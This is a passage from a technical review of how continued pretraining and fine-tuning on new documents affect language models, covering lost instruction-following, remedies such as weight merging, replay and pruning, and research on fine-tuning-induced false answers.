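| Zhang, Cui and colleagues | The same generated text under both losses, Llama 2 7B | SFT, in all nine comparisons | Scoring that favours short answers, and different LoRA settings |
| Choi | 40 passages with or without questions, Qwen3-14B | Passages with questions, by 1.8 points | A difference within the noise, and more training items in the run with questions |
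| Pulici and colleagues | Pairs with or without their article, one adapter per article | Pairs alone on questions, pairs with the article on blanks | The winner depends on the test |

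## What else changes in the model: forgetting, lost instruction-following and false answers

The comparisons so far cover only questions about the documents. The same training also changes how the model handles other requests, because the model uses the same weights for many purposes and the loss measures only the training data. An update that raises the probability of a librarian's name can lower the probability of an older fact, and the loss does not reflect that decrease.

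CPT and SFT put different abilities at risk. An instruction-tuned model receives requests in a chat format, with special tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the answer begins. Plain passages contain neither these tokens nor any requests, so CPT gives the model practice in continuing text but not in answering requests. Question-answer pairs keep the chat format but all make the same kind of request, so after training on thousands of them, a model may be worse at summarising, keeping to a word limit or writing at length.

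### The cost in general skills

Kou and colleagues tested their trained models on three general benchmarks. IFEval contains instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects. The version of MSBench they used has 200 general requests, and other models grade the answers. The table gives the IFEval scores in per cent. The last two columns differ only in the model that CPT started from.

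| Collection and model | No training | Short SFT | CPT then SFT, from the instruction-tuned model | CPT then SFT, from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC, Llama 3.2 3B | 77.1 | 54.2 | 43.5 | 26.4 |
| CC, Phi-4-mini | 77.2 | 47.8 | 43.3 | no base model |
| CC, Qwen3 4B | 84.8 | 51.1 | not tested | 31.8 |
| CC, SmolLM3 3B | 77.1 | 35.6 | not tested | 26.9 |
| CCI, Llama 3.2 3B | 77.1 | 61.2 | 29.0 | 24.2 |
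| CCI, Phi-4-mini | 77.2 | 47.8 | not tested | no base model |
| CCI, Qwen3 4B | 84.8 | 45.6 | not tested | 29.6 |
| CCI, SmolLM3 3B | 77.1 | 41.7 | not tested | 24.1 |

Three epochs of SFT lowered scores by 16 to 42 points. Larger models lost skills too. Qwen3 32B's score on CC fell from 87.5% to 58.5%.

The scores in the last column are lower still, partly because of CPT and partly because those runs started from a base model. Three epochs of questions about documents cannot replace the instruction tuning that a base model lacks. The Llama runs show the size of each effect. On CC, adding CPT to SFT lowered the score by 10.7 points, and starting from the base model lowered it by another 17.1. On CCI, CPT lowered the score by 32.2 points and starting from the base model by another 4.8. CPT also covered more than twice as many texts on CCI as on CC (10,769 compared with 4,425) for the same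 16 epochs.

Some of the losses occur because the model answers in the wrong format. On MMLU, Qwen3 4B fell from 65.8% to 8.8% after short SFT on CC. The questions have four options, so a model that had forgotten everything and guessed would still score about 25%. The test requires a single letter and stops the model after 10 tokens, but the training pairs have paragraph-long answers, so the model probably often began a paragraph instead of giving a letter. Training on pairs with two-word answers would presumably shorten answers that ought to be long.

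The damage probably depends on how narrow the training text is. General skills changed little when Öncel and colleagues trained on varied web pages, but declined sharply when Mousavi and colleagues trained on the same 100 pages. Neither result measures instruction-following as directly as IFEval does.

### Merging the trained model with the original

Kou and colleagues repair some of the damage after training, without any new data, by merging the trained weights with the original ones. The simplest merge keeps only part of each change:

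$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{trained}} - \theta_0).$$

Here $\theta_0$ stands for the original instruction-tuned weights and $\lambda$ for the fraction of each weight's change to keep. Suppose training moved one weight from 0.40 to 0.50 and another from 0.200 to 0.201. With $\lambda = 0.7$, the merged weights are 0.47 and 0.2007. TIES instead keeps the largest changes in full and undoes the rest. If it keeps the largest 30%, the first weight would probably stay at 0.50 and the second would return to 0.200.

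For each model, Kou and colleagues tried twelve merges and chose one on validation data, giving priority to accuracy on the documents. For Qwen3 32B, merging after reconstruction and SFT lowered document accuracy from 63.9% to 62.8%, but raised IFEval from 53.0% to 67.0%, MMLU from 63.0% to 74.5% and MSBench from 44.5% to 72.5%. This brought MMLU close to its original 74.8%, but left IFEval 20 points below its original score. Over the eight settings with smaller models, merging changed document accuracy by between −6.6 and +2.8 points, with an average loss of under one point.

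Replay and pruning are alternatives to the merge. Replay mixes old material into the new training data. In this experiment, general instructions replaced a quarter of the question-answer pairs. The pruning method, FAPM, scores the changes to the weights, keeps a tenth of them and resets the rest. The table compares the remedies on CC, in per cent.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B, documents | Llama 3.2 3B, IFEval | Qwen3 4B, documents | Qwen3 4B, IFEval |
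|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 11.2 | 77.1 | 34.3 | 84.8 |
| Short SFT | 35.5 | 54.2 | 42.4 | 51.1 |
| Short SFT with LoRA | 22.5 | 64.0 | 31.3 | 68.2 |
| Short SFT with replay | 30.8 | 56.7 | 42.8 | 69.7 |
| Reconstruction then SFT, merged | 36.5 | 60.2 | 50.5 | 59.8 |
| Reconstruction then SFT, pruned | 22.4 | 74.5 | 44.1 | 82.6 |

No remedy is best for both instruction-following and document accuracy. Pruning restored nearly all of Qwen's instruction-following and left its document accuracy 10 points above the untrained model's. Many users might prefer this pruned model to the merged one. For Llama, pruning removed more than half of what training had taught. Replay worked well for Qwen but lowered Llama's document accuracy by almost five points, perhaps because the model saw a quarter fewer pairs about the documents. LoRA's poor document scores may come from its learning rate, which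 was no higher than for full training.

### Training the base model and transferring the change

Another method, RE-Adapt by Fleshman and Van Durme, trains the model on passages without its instruction tuning, then adds the instruction tuning back. To test whether this protects older knowledge, they asked models trained on 2020 news about both the news and unrelated facts from Natural Questions. The table gives the percentage of the expected answer's words that appear, in order, in the model's answer.

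| Model | Questions | Before training | Instruction-tuned model trained directly | RE-Adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | News | 33 | 38 | 46 |
| Llama 3 8B | Unrelated | 46 | 39 | 52 |
| Gemma 7B | News | 20 | 31 | 33 |
| Gemma 7B | Unrelated | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Mistral 7B | News | 29 | 36 | 37 |
| Mistral 7B | Unrelated | 33 | 27 | 37 |

Direct training on the news lowered Llama's and Mistral's scores on unrelated questions by six or seven points, and RE-Adapt avoided this loss. With RE-Adapt, two models even did better on these questions than before training. Since the questions are unrelated to the news, the gain probably comes from restoring only half of the instruction tuning. Restoring only half could also weaken habits that Fleshman and Van Durme didn't measure, because they tested only question answering.

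Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues (2026), in *DKL*, keep the instruction tuning at full strength. With $\beta = 1$, the RE-Adapt formula reduces to

$$W' = W_{\text{instruct}} + \alpha K,$$

where $K$ is again the change from training the base model on the documents. They tried four values of $\alpha$ between 0.25 and 1 and chose the best on validation questions. The training data also include some question-answer pairs, amounting to half as many words as the documents, with the loss on every token.

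DKL's main addition is to give the base model the instruction-tuned model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens, before training. The chat markers may have no useful embedding in the base model, so a change trained in the base model can fit the instruction-tuned model badly. Replacing only the 50 embeddings that differed most worked about as well as replacing them all.

DKL raised the closed-book accuracy of Mistral 7B from 53.7% to 73.8% on a technical handbook of about 15,000 words, and from 17.6% to 25.8% on ten long articles. Two methods that train only on question-answer pairs scored 56.9% and 64.2% on the handbook and did worse than the original model on the articles. With retrieval, DKL raised accuracy from 54.2% to 79.3% on handbook questions where the search had failed. DKL's advantage was less consistent with Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 80.2% with DKL and 82.8%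 with the better of the two pair-only methods when using retrieval on the same handbook.

The evidence that DKL preserves general skills is weaker. Llama's average over five tests of knowledge and reasoning was 19.85 before training and 19.84 after DKL. The methods that train only on question-answer pairs lost about one point, so these tests show little difference between the approaches. None of the tests measures how well a model follows instructions, the ability DKL is meant to protect. The method also needs a released base model, which many developers do not provide.

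### False answers about facts the model knew

A model that forgets can also give a confident wrong answer to a question it used to answer correctly. Gekhman and colleagues tested in 2024 whether SFT on new facts causes this. They used PaLM 2-S, a Google model from 2023, and questions such as "Where is Paris located?". To find out what the model knew, they asked each question 170 times, with varying example questions in the prompt. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer.

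They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts and trained on each for up to 50 epochs. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to repeat the known ones. Its accuracy on test questions, which covered other facts, peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when it had fitted most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. It then fell as the model fitted the rest. A simple equation describes most of the variation in accuracy:

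$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u.$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown facts the model has fitted. If half the set is unknown, the predicted accuracy is 40.6% when the model has fitted only the known half and 36.4% when it has fitted both halves. This predicted loss of 4.2 points matches the measured drop from 43.0% at the best epoch to 38.8% at the end. The model also did worse on kinds of question that were absent from the training set.

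Teaching a model new documents is closest to the extreme case, in which the model knows none of the training facts beforehand. In that case, accuracy fell from 37.5% at the best epoch to 25.8% at the end of training. On facts that the model had known reliably before training, it fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

The remedies that Gekhman and colleagues tested do not suit teaching a model new facts. Early stopping ends training before the model has learned the new facts, and filtering out unknown examples removes those facts from the data. Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" teaches the model to decline to answer. The model trained this way answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, which is about 36% of all the questions, compared with 43% for the model that answered everything.

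### What later experiments confirmed and changed

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same effect in newer models. They trained the models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested them on other known facts. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, accuracy on these other facts fell by about 15 points from its peak. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters ended 11 to 12 points below versions trained only on known facts. Accuracy fell further on facts that a model had known only some of the time, from 64% to 43% in the smallest model.

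But Kaplan and colleagues also found a way to teach the model new facts while keeping most of the old ones. Their method, self-distillation, first trains the model for one epoch on known facts and saves a copy. It then trains on everything, with a penalty for drifting from the copy, like the one that Mousavi and colleagues added to CPT. The model lost about 2 points on old facts instead of 15, and learned almost as many new facts as with ordinary SFT. LoRA, weight decay and penalties on the weights themselves all helped little. The drift penalty helped much less in Mousavi and colleagues' experiment, but the experiments differ in too many ways to tell whether the reason is that one used CPT and the other SFT.

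Freezing part of the model prevented forgetting only when it also prevented learning. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers of their smallest model, it learned 1% of the new facts. When they trained only the feed-forward layers, it learned 94% and forgot as much as it did when they trained the whole model. This makes it more likely that Mousavi and colleagues, and also Yang, Song and colleagues, weakened their continued pretraining runs by training only two kinds of attention matrix. However, Kaplan and colleagues' larger models still learned enough through their full attention layers to cause forgetting.

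### Why some new facts do more harm than others

Kaplan and colleagues tested two explanations for the false answers. One is that SFT teaches a model to answer whether or not it knows the fact, and the other is that the model runs out of capacity to store facts. They taught Qwen2.5 1.5B which countries invented places belong to. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, and others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. With a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after training on the name-like places and by at most 4 after training on the identifiers. Neither explanation accounts for the difference, because both sets gave the model the same practice in answering and the same number of facts to store.

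Kaplan and colleagues attribute it to overlap. In their simplified account, a model stores a fact by linking its representation of the subject to the answer. Learning a new fact at learning rate $\eta$ then changes the score of a possible answer to an old question by

$$\eta \times (\text{effect on that answer}) \times (k_{\text{new}} \cdot k_{\text{old}}),$$

where $k_{\text{new}}$ and $k_{\text{old}}$ are the lists of numbers that represent the two subjects. Their product is large when the model represents the subjects similarly. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes Milan a little towards Greece. Places with names between the two types fit this account. With 10,000 facts of each type, the loss rose from 2.1 points for identifiers through 3.8 and 7.2 to 10.3 for the most name-like places. If this holds for documents, a list of clients should do more damage than a catalogue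 of part numbers.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that the mix of facts matters as well as the number. They first used CPT to teach Qwen2.5 1.5B facts about invented people, which made those facts known, and then ran SFT on questions about four kinds of fact, such as a person's university. When every example of one kind was new, accuracy on known facts of that kind fell by more than half after three epochs, and accuracy on unrelated questions about the real world also fell. The damage was smaller when some examples of the same kind were known, or when a few known facts were added late in training.

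This suggests an advantage for training on documents before question-answer pairs about them. The model has already seen the facts in the documents, so the SFT stage introduces fewer new ones. But the forgetting may simply have happened earlier, during the CPT stage.

### Whether passages have the same effect

Gekhman et al. and Kaplan et al. trained only on question-answer pairs, and Dang et al. cover new facts in CPT only in a supplement to their main experiments. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein et al., 2025) gives the clearest evidence on passages. It trained models from scratch on generated biographies, then continued training on biographies of new people. Within a few hundred updates, the models lost much of what they knew about the original people and had learned very little about the new ones. The loss was worse when there were more new people. It did not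 occur when training continued on some of the original people, so the new facts caused it.

Replay, which mixed biographies of the original people into the new data, reduced the final loss and helped the models recover, but it did not prevent the early collapse. A short run on new passages may therefore end after the model's recall of old facts has dropped but before it has reliably learned the new ones.

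The models' attention hardly changed during the collapse, and a tiny network without attention layers showed the same pattern. Zucchet and colleagues conclude that learning new facts corrupts the facts already stored in the feed-forward layers, which fits the overlap account. But Dang and colleagues found that their models attended less to the person's name after learning new facts, and that the models with the weakest attention gave the most false answers. This evidence is correlational, and their models learned from question-answer pairs, so both effects may be real.

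Öncel and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues both measured forgetting after CPT on ordinary documents. Their findings are consistent with this, but neither result distinguishes false answers from refusals or answers in the wrong format.

Training on passages can also produce false answers without any forgetting. As Zucchet and colleagues' models learned about the people in their training biographies, they began to give confident but wrong details about people who were not in them. The models were somewhat less confident about these people than about those in the biographies, so a system might be able to flag some of the false details.
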